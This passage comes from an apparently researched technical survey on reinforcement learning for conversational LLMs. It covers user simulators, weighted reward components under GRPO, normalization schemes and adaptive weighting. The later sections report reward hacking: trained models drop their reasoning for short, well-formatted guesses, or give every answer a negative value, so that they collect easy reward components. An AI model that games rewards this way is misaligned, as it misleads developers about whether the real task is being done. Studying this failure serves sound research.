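This worst-case limit is loose. In a ten-turn conversation, the two totals can't differ by more than $20R_{\max}$, so the formula gives no useful limit once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.36. Real values of $\delta$ are probably higher, since people and simulators seldom choose the same words. The limit grows quadratically with conversation length only if there is a reward at every turn. With a single reward at the end, as in RLVER and in Wang, Yuan and colleagues' own experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows linearly.

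Those experiments compared three ways of training a 4-billion-parameter model. With static contexts, the policy writes the next reply to a recorded conversation, so it never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. With interactive training, it talks to a simulated user. The third method also uses a simulated user, but one that has first learned to imitate the user's side of existing conversations, a step the paper calls calibration.

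| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Document editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Static contexts | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Interactive, ordinary simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Interactive, calibrated simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

The editing score measures word overlap with a target document. Training with the ordinary simulator improved mathematics but left the model worse at editing than before training. Wang, Yuan and colleagues blame simulators that accept flawed work or give away the answer. However, the editing reward came from comparing the final document with the target, not from the simulator. The simulator's approval alone therefore can't explain the decline in editing, and the conversations themselves must have been poor practice.

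Calibrating the simulator reversed the harm in editing, but its 2.2-point advantage in mathematics is within the variation between runs. The paper describes the calibrated simulator as matching human behavior, but the conversations it imitated came from Qwen3-235B, a larger language model that was also playing a user. The experiment therefore shows that a better simulator can improve training, but it doesn't show how closely either simulator resembles real people.

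In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, the most common approach. Another was the same model further trained on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Separate judges supplied the reward in both cases. Then 283 real people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

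Training raised the first assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with the same role-playing simulator it had trained with. Real people preferred it to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have seen a 20-point improvement that was not reflected in people's preferences.

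On a benchmark drawn from real conversations, giving the role-playing model varied personas raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55.4% to 61.3%, still below the 68.4% for the WildChat simulator. Increasing the WildChat simulator from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate further, to 75.0%, but a larger role-playing model did not help significantly. A larger simulator seems to improve training only when it has real users to imitate.

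Real users can also be difficult, and *MIMESIS* trains its simulator on 13 categories of difficult behavior. This training raised the simulator's realism scores, and the simulator still behaved normally in nearly all the scenarios that called for an ordinary user. RLVER's demanding users, by contrast, were stricter throughout.

Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes, but even one that has learned from real people may not do so during training. WildChat records how people responded to chatbots in 2023 and 2024. As the assistant's replies become less like those chatbots' replies, the simulator has to extrapolate, just as a preference reward model does.

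## Adding reward components with fixed weights

A developer may have a format check, a tool-call check and a judge's score for the same conversation, but GRPO compares rollouts by a single reward. The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for component $k$, and $w_k$ is a constant weight that the developer sets before training. A component's influence depends on how much its score varies between rollouts as well as on its weight, and sometimes the weight has no effect. Weights of 0.8 for completing the task and 0.2 for correct formatting therefore don't necessarily make the task four times as important.

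### What partial success earns

Suppose a restaurant assistant has two indicator rewards, $t$ for booking the right table and $f$ for valid formatting. Instead of adding them, the developer could multiply them, take the smaller one, or make one a precondition for the other.

| Outcome | Weighted sum $0.8t + 0.2f$ | Product $tf$ | Minimum | Precondition $t(0.8 + 0.2f)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
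| Format only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A weighted sum lets a policy that can't yet make bookings learn to format its output, but it also rewards conversations that did nothing for the customer. Multiplying the components, as τ²-bench does, or taking their minimum gives no partial credit.

The last column is a form of gating. Li, Woo and colleagues write it as

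$$R = t\,\frac{1 + \lambda f}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The table uses $\lambda = 0.25$. With $\lambda = 1$, the value in their experiments, the task alone earns 0.5. *RLVER* instead makes the format the precondition.

The product and the minimum are equal when every reward is 0 or 1, but they can differ for graded scores. Suppose a judge gives one reply 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for politeness, and another reply 0.6 for both. An equally weighted average favors the first reply (0.65 against 0.60), the minimum favors the second (0.6 against 0.4), and the product gives both 0.36. With the minimum, a reply gains nothing from improving its better score. Constant weights have no effect in a product under GRPO, because they multiply every reward in the group by the same factor, which cancels when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

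Requiring a conversation to pass every check makes rewards scarce. If there are five independent checks and the policy passes each one half the time, only one rollout in 32 earns a reward. About 78% of groups of eight rollouts then contain no success, so the policy learns nothing from them. The main argument for adding reward components is that a weighted sum would still distinguish a rollout that passes four checks from one that passes only one.

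### Fitted and hand-set weights

In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed estimating the weights from users' ratings. PARADISE was a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, not for training them. Users rate their satisfaction after each conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings from a measure of task success, $\kappa$, and several costs, $c_i$:

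$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The function $\mathcal{N}$ subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Without this step, the weight for a delay would depend on whether the developer measured it in seconds or minutes.

Walker and colleagues demonstrated the method on invented data for 16 users of two train-timetable agents. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances, which correct misunderstandings, a weight of 0.78. The first agent had higher task success, but the second scored higher overall because it needed fewer repairs.

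Walker later used the method to train ELVIS, a telephone assistant for email, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*. Data from 219 conversations with 73 people produced this formula, which became the reward at the end of each conversation:

$$0.27\,\text{completion} + 0.54\,\text{recognition} - 0.09\,\text{interruptions} + 0.15\,\text{rejections}$$

Completion is whether the user thought the task succeeded, and recognition measures how well the system understood speech. With six new users, average satisfaction was 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 during training. The difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.047$).

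The positive weight for rejections is odd, because a rejection is a turn in which ELVIS says that it didn't understand. Perhaps users preferred repeating themselves to being misunderstood. But the regression was fitted to past conversations, and a policy that earns reward for rejections may produce many more of them where they don't help. ELVIS had little opportunity to do this, since it learned only who should lead the conversation and how to read and summarize messages. A language model that writes its own replies has far more opportunity to produce unhelpful rejections.

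In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) set their reward weights by hand. Their chatbot had no task to complete, and they wanted to keep it from getting stuck in loops of "I don't know what you are talking about". They gave a weight of 0.25 to replies that were unlikely to prompt a dull response, 0.25 to replies that added something new, and 0.5 to coherence with the previous turns.

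These weights add up to 1, but a component's influence also depends on how much its score varies. The novelty score is the negative logarithm of the similarity between a speaker's consecutive turns, so it varies by about 0.6 if the similarity ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. The score for avoiding dull responses is an average negative log probability per token, so it varies by about 2.3 if the typical probability ranges from 0.03 to 0.3. With these invented but plausible ranges, the score for avoiding dull responses has about four times the effect of the novelty score, even though both have the same weight.

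At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted weights to rules about how a chatbot should refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. They added the rules to the score from a preference reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimate of the probability that a yes-or-no statement is true, for example that the reply contains a short apology or judgmental language. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies of known relative quality for each prompt. They then minimized the average of

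$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse reply}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better reply})\big)$$

over pairs of replies. If the better reply scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.5, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Because the comparison uses the total reward, the rules can gain enough weight to overrule the preference model when it scores the wrong reply higher. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop.

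Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights, from 1 for an ideal reply to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied all of them by ten. The ratios between the weights stayed the same, but the share of refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%, because the rules now had more influence relative to the preference model. Fitted weights raised the share to 76.7%. On a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, the original, multiplied and fitted weights scored similarly, at 93.1%, 92.9% and 94.1%, so the main benefit of fitting was better refusal style.

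### Weight times spread

Substituting the weighted sum into GRPO's formula shows what each component contributes to the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{ik} - \bar r_k)}{s_R}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is rollout $i$'s score on component $k$, $\bar r_k$ is the group's average on that component, and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the total reward. All components share the same denominator, so their relative influence depends on the numerators. A component's numerator typically has size $w_k s_k$, where $s_k$ is the component's standard deviation within the group. This product is the component's effective weight. If every rollout gets the same score on a component, $s_k$ is zero and the component has no effect, whatever its nominal weight.

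If a fraction $p$ of the group earns an indicator reward, $s_k = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the rollouts pass. The table shows an invented training run with groups of eight rollouts, a task weight of 1 and a format weight of 0.2.

| Stage | Valid format | Task done | Effective weight of format | Effective weight of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.09 | 0 |
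| Middle | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Late | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 | 0.50 |

The components' relative influence never matches the developer's ratio of 5 to 1. Format has all the influence at first, the task has about 3.3 times as much as format in the middle, and format has none at the end. This last stage is convenient because the format check stops affecting training once the policy has learned the format. If some rollouts later break the format, format scores vary again and the penalty returns.

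Graded scores can create larger imbalances. In *SAW*'s reward, for example, correctness can vary six times as much as format before weighting. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one component with a large scale accounts for about 91% of the combined reward's variance. *MO-GRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO may ignore a component with small variance.

Overlap between components matters too. For two components, the variance of the total is

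$$s_R^2 = w_1^2 s_1^2 + w_2^2 s_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\,\mathrm{cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

If one check tests the tool name and another tests the whole call, most rollouts that pass one will pass the other, so the two act almost like a single check with their combined weight. In the PARADISE demonstration, the number of utterances correlated at 0.91 with the number of repairs, and Walker and colleagues left the utterance count out of the final formula. Setting weights by hand doesn't reveal this kind of overlap.

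### When the weight cancels

Sometimes the weight disappears from the calculation completely. Suppose that one of eight rollouts has valid formatting, the other seven do not, and none completes the task. If the format weight is $w$, the rewards are $w$ and seven zeros. The mean is $w/8$ and the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{7}/8$, so the advantage of the well-formatted rollout is

$$\frac{w - w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = \frac{7}{\sqrt 7} = \sqrt 7 \approx 2.65$$

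Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 give the same result. The refusal in the refund example got an advantage of +2.65 for the same reason. Li, Woo and colleagues derive the general rule that if a group contains only two different rewards and $K$ of its $n$ rollouts get the higher one, each of those $K$ rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-K)/K}$, however small the difference between the rewards.

The weight matters again once the group contains a third level of reward. In the next table, one of the eight rollouts has valid formatting but doesn't complete the task, and either zero or one of the others does both. Completing the task has a weight of 1, and the remaining rollouts earn nothing.

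| Advantage | Format weight 0.1 | Format weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Format-only rollout, no success in the group | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Format-only rollout, one success in the group | −0.14 | +0.50 |
| The successful rollout | +2.63 | +2.50 |

When one rollout in the group succeeds, GRPO discourages the format-only rollout at the lower weight and reinforces it at the higher weight. The switch happens at a weight of 1/6, where the format-only rollout's reward equals the group average.

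The weight therefore has the least control on hard scenarios. If the policy completes a task 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no success. At a success rate of 20%, the share is 17%. (Li, Woo and colleagues connect this cancellation with the way an easy component can take over training.)

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, restores the weight's effect. The format-only rollout in a group without successes then has an advantage of 0.09 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.44 with a weight of 0.5. The component's effect also still depends on its spread and scale.

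### Normalizing each component first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines a related loss of information. Its simplest example has two rollouts and two equally weighted rewards, each either 0 or 1, so each rollout totals 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
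| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(These values use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n - 1$. The version in the earlier examples divides by $n$ and would give −1 and +1 for GRPO.)

When GRPO compares two rollouts and one fails both checks, the other gets the same credit whether it passes one check or both. Liu and colleagues argue that passing both should produce a stronger signal. The practical loss is smaller than it may appear from the table, because a larger group can contain totals of 0, 1 and 2 together, and GRPO then ranks all three. But GRPO still loses the difference in size between one group's improvement and another's.

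*BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that information is also lost within a group. Two rollouts with the same weighted sum always get the same advantage, even if one was rewarded for the task and the other for formatting. Unequal weights avoid many of these ties, but they don't restore the lost differences in size.

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each component before adding:

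$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik} - \bar r_k}{s_k}$$

It then subtracts the mean of these sums across the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation. This step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add components. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. *MO-GRPO* had already proposed normalizing each component separately, and for evaluation, PARADISE did something similar across a set of conversations.

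Every component that varies within the group now has a spread of 1 before weighting, so differences in scale no longer distort the weights. Before the batch step, the format-only rollout in the cancellation example gets 0.26 with a weight of 0.1 and 1.32 with a weight of 0.5. That difference remains after the batch step as long as task success varies within other groups in the batch. If no rollout in the batch completes the task, only format differences remain, and the batch step cancels the weight again.

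GDPO doesn't recover every lost distinction either. In Liu and colleagues' second example, two rollouts pass only one check and a third passes only the other. GRPO assigns zero to all three, and so does GDPO with equal weights, although Liu and colleagues say it would not. The two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so they add up to zero. Li, Woo and colleagues' analysis implies the same result. Unequal weights would separate the rollouts.

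Normalization can also magnify trivial differences. If a judge gives eight replies scores between 0.80 and 0.82, dividing by their small standard deviation makes those differences as influential as the difference between passing and failing a check. This matters little for indicator rewards, but it could turn a noisy judge's random variation into a strong training signal.

Later work raises further objections. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that positively correlated components still reinforce one another, so two checks that measure nearly the same thing count almost double. According to *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and components that pull the policy in different directions can still interfere with each other.

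### Results on tool calls, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 tool-calling examples, using a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward ranging from −3 to 3. They ran each method five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. "Accuracy" is the average over three groups of tests, one of which is multi-turn conversations.

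| Model and training | Accuracy | Multi-turn accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, untrained | 17.9% | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 2.0% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 2.5% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, untrained | 31.9% | 1.4% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 3.1% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 4.6% | 82.2% |

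GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 points for the larger one. Both models still failed more than 95% of the multi-turn tests, so the gain came mostly from single-turn tool calls.

The improvement could come from GDPO's more distinct advantages or from the greater influence it gives the format reward, which had a much smaller range than the correctness reward. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would help separate these explanations.

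The version without the division learned correctness about as well as GDPO during training but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The cancellation example suggests another possible reason. When all rollouts in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales the remaining format differences up to full size, while the version without the division leaves them small. This rescaling makes a format weight hard to control, but it may also have helped the model learn the format.

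On mathematics, Liu and colleagues used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of competition problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Both methods shortened its answers, GDPO more than GRPO. For code, they rewarded passing tests, staying short and avoiding crashes, and the results were less clear. Models trained with the two methods passed similar shares of the tests on all four benchmarks, but those trained with GDPO wrote programs that crashed slightly less often, and fewer of their answers ran too long.

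### Setting priorities

Developers using GDPO can set priorities by changing the weights on the normalized components. Liu and colleagues found this unreliable when one component was much easier to satisfy than another. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points.

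Their alternative is to make the harder component a precondition:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and at most 4,000 tokens long} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A short wrong answer now receives no reward. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the problems, but 85.6% of its answers exceeded the length limit.

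Allowing only correct answers to earn the new length reward also changes the effective weights, because correctness now influences the total through both components. Smaller adjustments to the length weight then had more predictable effects. As Liu and colleagues lowered this weight from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily.

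## How an easy component takes over training

A developer may combine a reward for correct answers with rewards for tidy formatting and brevity. Training on a combined reward like this can raise the total while correctness falls, even when every component is sensible on its own. Two teams reported such training runs in 2026, using single prompts, mostly in mathematics and code, rather than multi-turn dialogue. The results matter for conversation because many dialogue rewards have the same structure. Chai and colleagues, for instance, add together indicators for the template, the function schema and task success, and a policy can learn the template long before it can complete the task.

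### Five steps of training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used three equally weighted rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer is right. The format reward is 1 if the response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length reward is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

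Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the average accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length rewards therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. Responses became much shorter, and soon most rollouts were short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points each.

Long attempts are risky under this reward, because a model that runs out of tokens before closing the answer block loses the points for format and length as well as the point for a correct answer. Suppose a share $u$ of attempts run out of tokens and a share $p$ finish with the right answer. An attempt then earns $2(1-u) + p$ on average, while a short wrong guess earns 2. The long attempt earns more on average only if $p > 2u$, so if a fifth of attempts run out of tokens, more than two fifths have to be correct.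 Before training, the model's average length score on the test problems was only 56%, so overruns were common.

Under these weights, a brief, correct answer would still earn the maximum 3 points. Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy gets stuck before it learns to produce such answers. Format and length are easy to improve early in training, and once nearly every rollout is short and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

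Their test results support this explanation. The last column of the table shows the equal-weight reward computed from the average scores on three sets of competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 1.38 |
| Fixed weights of 1, 1 and 1 | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 2.26 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 2.40 |
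| DRBO, favoring components that are improving | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 2.42 |
| AMRP | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 2.00 |

Training with equal weights left the model much less accurate than before. Two other runs produced models that were more accurate and also had a higher equal-weight total, so a better policy was possible even by the developer's own formula. One of these runs used DRBO, an earlier method that also changes weights during training. Yuan and colleagues' method, AMRP, produced the most accurate model, but its format and length scores were about 25 points lower than with fixed weights. AMRP is the better choice only for a developer who cares more about correct answers than about format and length.

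### Weights that follow the rewards

AMRP, short for adaptive multi-reward projection, recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each component $i$, it keeps running estimates of the average reward $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. In the mathematics experiments, it then computes three factors:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \qquad V_i = 1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}, \qquad P_i = \text{softplus}(-5\Delta_i)$$

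Here $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the components' averages. The function $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$ stays near zero when $x$ is well below zero and grows roughly in line with $x$ when it is well above. $S_i$ is large when a component lags behind the others, $V_i$ when its rewards vary a lot relative to their average, and $P_i$ when its average is falling. (A small constant that prevents division by zero is left out here.) With $K$ components, the new weight is

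$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

so the weights always average 1.

Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.10, format and length average 0.95 each, and none of these averages is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87, while format and length get about 0.07 each. A wrong answer with the right format and length now earns about 0.13 instead of 2.

With weights this lopsided, AMRP comes close to training on accuracy alone until accuracy catches up. Yuan and colleagues did not compare it with a run that used only the accuracy reward, so it is unclear how much the adaptation improves on leaving out the format and length rewards. The 60.7% also comes from a single run with the best of the settings they tried. Other settings gave between 54.5% and 59.1%, and two of them ended slightly below the untrained model. One of the three test sets has only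 30 distinct problems, so a few answers can shift the average.

Accuracy did not collapse in every run with equal weights. With the same weights, GDPO reached 52.5% accuracy and PPO 54.3%, close to the model's starting point. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with equal weights under GRPO, and to 18.6% with AMRP.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and another for citations. In one case, the passages contained the answer, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never named him. On one of the two question sets, training with fixed reward weights raised the Qwen3 model's citation score from 39.0 to 44.6 but lowered its correctness score from 22.2 to 18.0. AMRP raised both, to 59.5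 and 23.5.

Their experiment closest to ordinary chat used a learned reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Fixed weights worked nearly as well as AMRP, averaging 78.9 compared with 79.5. The three scores mostly rose together, so no component could improve much by making the others worse. But the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the experiment can't show whether the responses were really better.

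Some independent evidence supports adjusting weights during training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model with four rewards. The format reward leveled off after about 50 steps, while the others were still improving. Their rule increases a component's weight when its average reward is below a target and reduces the weight when the average is above it. With GRPO and fixed weights, the judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark was 87.5%, lower than the 89.5% it had reached by imitation alone. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 90.0%. With GDPO, accuracy was 89.7% with fixed weights and 91.3% with adaptive weights.

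AMRP has no information about which component matters most. It gives a large weight to any component that lags, so a check that wrongly fails most conversations would gain influence just as a difficult task would.

### Why equal treatment favors the easy component

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues describe a different mechanism, in which the shortcut actually earns more than an honest attempt. They analyze a simple model with one prompt and two indicator rewards, one for the main task and one for something easier, such as brevity. The policy can pursue the main reward, pursue the easy one, or do something that earns neither.

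| Action | Earns both | Main only | Easy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_{\text{main}}$ | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| $a_{\text{easy}}$ | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| $a_0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are. If $\eta = 0$, no response can earn both. The number $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt at the main task succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards. The easy action always earns the easy reward.

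A function $f$ combines the two rewards into one. Li, Woo and colleagues call it symmetric if exchanging the two rewards makes no difference, as in an equally weighted sum. They also assume that earning one reward is better than earning neither, and that earning both is at least as good as earning one:

$$f(0,0) < f(0,1) = f(1,0) \le f(1,1)$$

The two actions earn both rewards equally often, so only the remaining cases separate them. In those cases, the easy action always earns one reward, while the main action does so only with probability $\rho$. The difference in average reward is therefore

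$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid a_{\text{easy}}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid a_{\text{main}}] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(0,1) - f(0,0)\big]$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The theorem states that under these conditions, GRPO's average update drives the policy entirely to the easy action:

$$\pi_t(a_{\text{easy}}) \to 1 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ updates. This holds for any group of at least two rollouts, any positive step size and any starting policy that gives every action some probability.

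Training can favor the easy action even when the main action is reliable. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the main action completes the main task 91% of the time, and the easy action completes it 10% of the time. But the sum of the two rewards averages 1.01 for the main action and 1.10 for the easy one. Li, Woo and colleagues calculated how training changes a policy that starts with a 45% probability of choosing the main action and a 5% probability of choosing the easy one. The main action became more likely at first, but after about 10,000 updates, the policy chose the easy action 99% of the time.

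The model simplifies training by holding the success rate $\rho$ fixed, although the point of training is to raise it. It also assumes that every update equals its exact average, with no sampling noise, clipping or KL penalty. The theorem gives no duration for the takeover, which needs a million updates in one of the paper's examples, far more than a real training run.

Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If only the main task matters, the outcome is reward hacking whenever $\rho > 0$. If the developer values the two rewards at $w_{\text{main}}$ and $w_{\text{easy}}$, with the main task worth more, it is reward hacking when $\rho\,w_{\text{main}} > w_{\text{easy}}$. If the developer values both equally, it is not reward hacking.

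### The brevity experiment

Li, Woo and colleagues then trained real models on difficult mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another of 1 for a response under 200 tokens. Some of these problems have short, correct solutions, so a response can earn both rewards. The table gives results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. "Pass@4" is the chance that at least one of four answers to a problem is correct.

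| Reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equally weighted sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| Gated brevity | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With the summed reward, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only an answer template with a guess in it. A smaller model trained the same way was asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, and it replied "1" in eight tokens instead of the correct answer, 4.

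The model trained on the sum still did better than the untrained one, probably because the untrained model often hit the 512-token limit before finishing. The damage is visible only in comparison with a model trained on correctness alone. The team also trained a Llama model that initially solved only about 6% of the same problem set. A similar collapse was almost invisible in its accuracy figures, which were 17.2% with the sum and 20.1% with correctness alone.

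In this experiment, the reward itself was at fault. The guessing model answered 20.7% of the test problems correctly and always kept its answers short, for an average of 1.21 points per response. The model trained with gated brevity would have earned only 1.14 under the same summed reward, even though it solved far more problems.

Taking the minimum of the two rewards also failed, even though it gives no reward to a short, wrong answer. It also gives none to a correct but long answer, so the model isn't rewarded for keeping the long reasoning it starts with. Normalizing each component separately, as MO-GRPO does, gave a pass@4 of 0.217.

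### Testing smaller weights

One possible remedy is to give the easy component less weight. Li, Woo and colleagues tested this with a deliberately faulty reward that gives 1 point for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative correct answer, so the reward almost always conflicts with correctness.

| Reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | 1.7B: negative answers | 4B: pass@4 | 4B: negative answers |
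|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100% |
| Correctness 0.9, negative 0.1 | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Gated negative reward | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected the 4-billion-parameter model but not the one with 1.7 billion. On the smaller model, the team tried weights for negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5. A smaller weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for correctness alone. For brevity, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed on both models. (Other researchers have varied weights in tutoring and patient dialogue.)

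The likely cause is that the weights cancel in groups with no correct answer, so GRPO reinforces a negative answer equally strongly at any positive weight. The larger model reached 50% accuracy with the correctness reward alone, compared with 31% for the smaller one, so it probably produced fewer such groups as training went on.

In the simple model, when no response can earn both rewards, the range of safe weights for the easy component shrinks quickly as the success rate on the main task falls. At a 90% success rate, any weight below the main weight is safe. At 50%, the weight has to stay below 52% of the main weight from a favorable starting policy, and below 29% from an unfavorable one. At 30%, those limits fall to 21% and less than 0.1%. Training problems vary in difficulty, and one fixed weight has to be safe for all of them.

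Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, might help. In the simple model, Dr. GRPO favors the main action as long as the ratio of the easy weight to the main weight is below $\rho$. A main weight of 0.9 and an easy weight of 0.1 would then be safe wherever attempts succeed more than 11% of the time. Li, Woo and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where it collapsed as the theory predicts, so their experiments don't show whether this simpler remedy works with unequal weights.

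An easy component can take over training in larger models too. When the reward components were weighted equally, a 30-billion-parameter model kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of training and then fell to 4.4% accuracy. A developer who stopped a trial run early would have missed the drop.

### Making the bonus conditional

Li, Woo and colleagues' own remedy is trust-anchored gating (TAG). It makes one component the anchor and pays the others only when the anchor is satisfied:

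$$R = r_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k r_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

This is the gating formula from the restaurant example, with a separate bonus of size $\lambda_k$ for each other component $r_k$. They prove that this formula reverses the earlier result for the simple model. If the main component is the anchor and both $\rho > 0$ and $\eta < 1$, GRPO's average update drives the policy to the main action for every positive $\lambda$.

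In the brevity experiment, TAG kept most of the accuracy and shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone. It also worked with rewards for fast programs. The 4-billion-parameter model earned a bonus for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, but no correct program was that fast. Training on the sum of the rewards lowered pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.108, while TAG kept it at 0.585.

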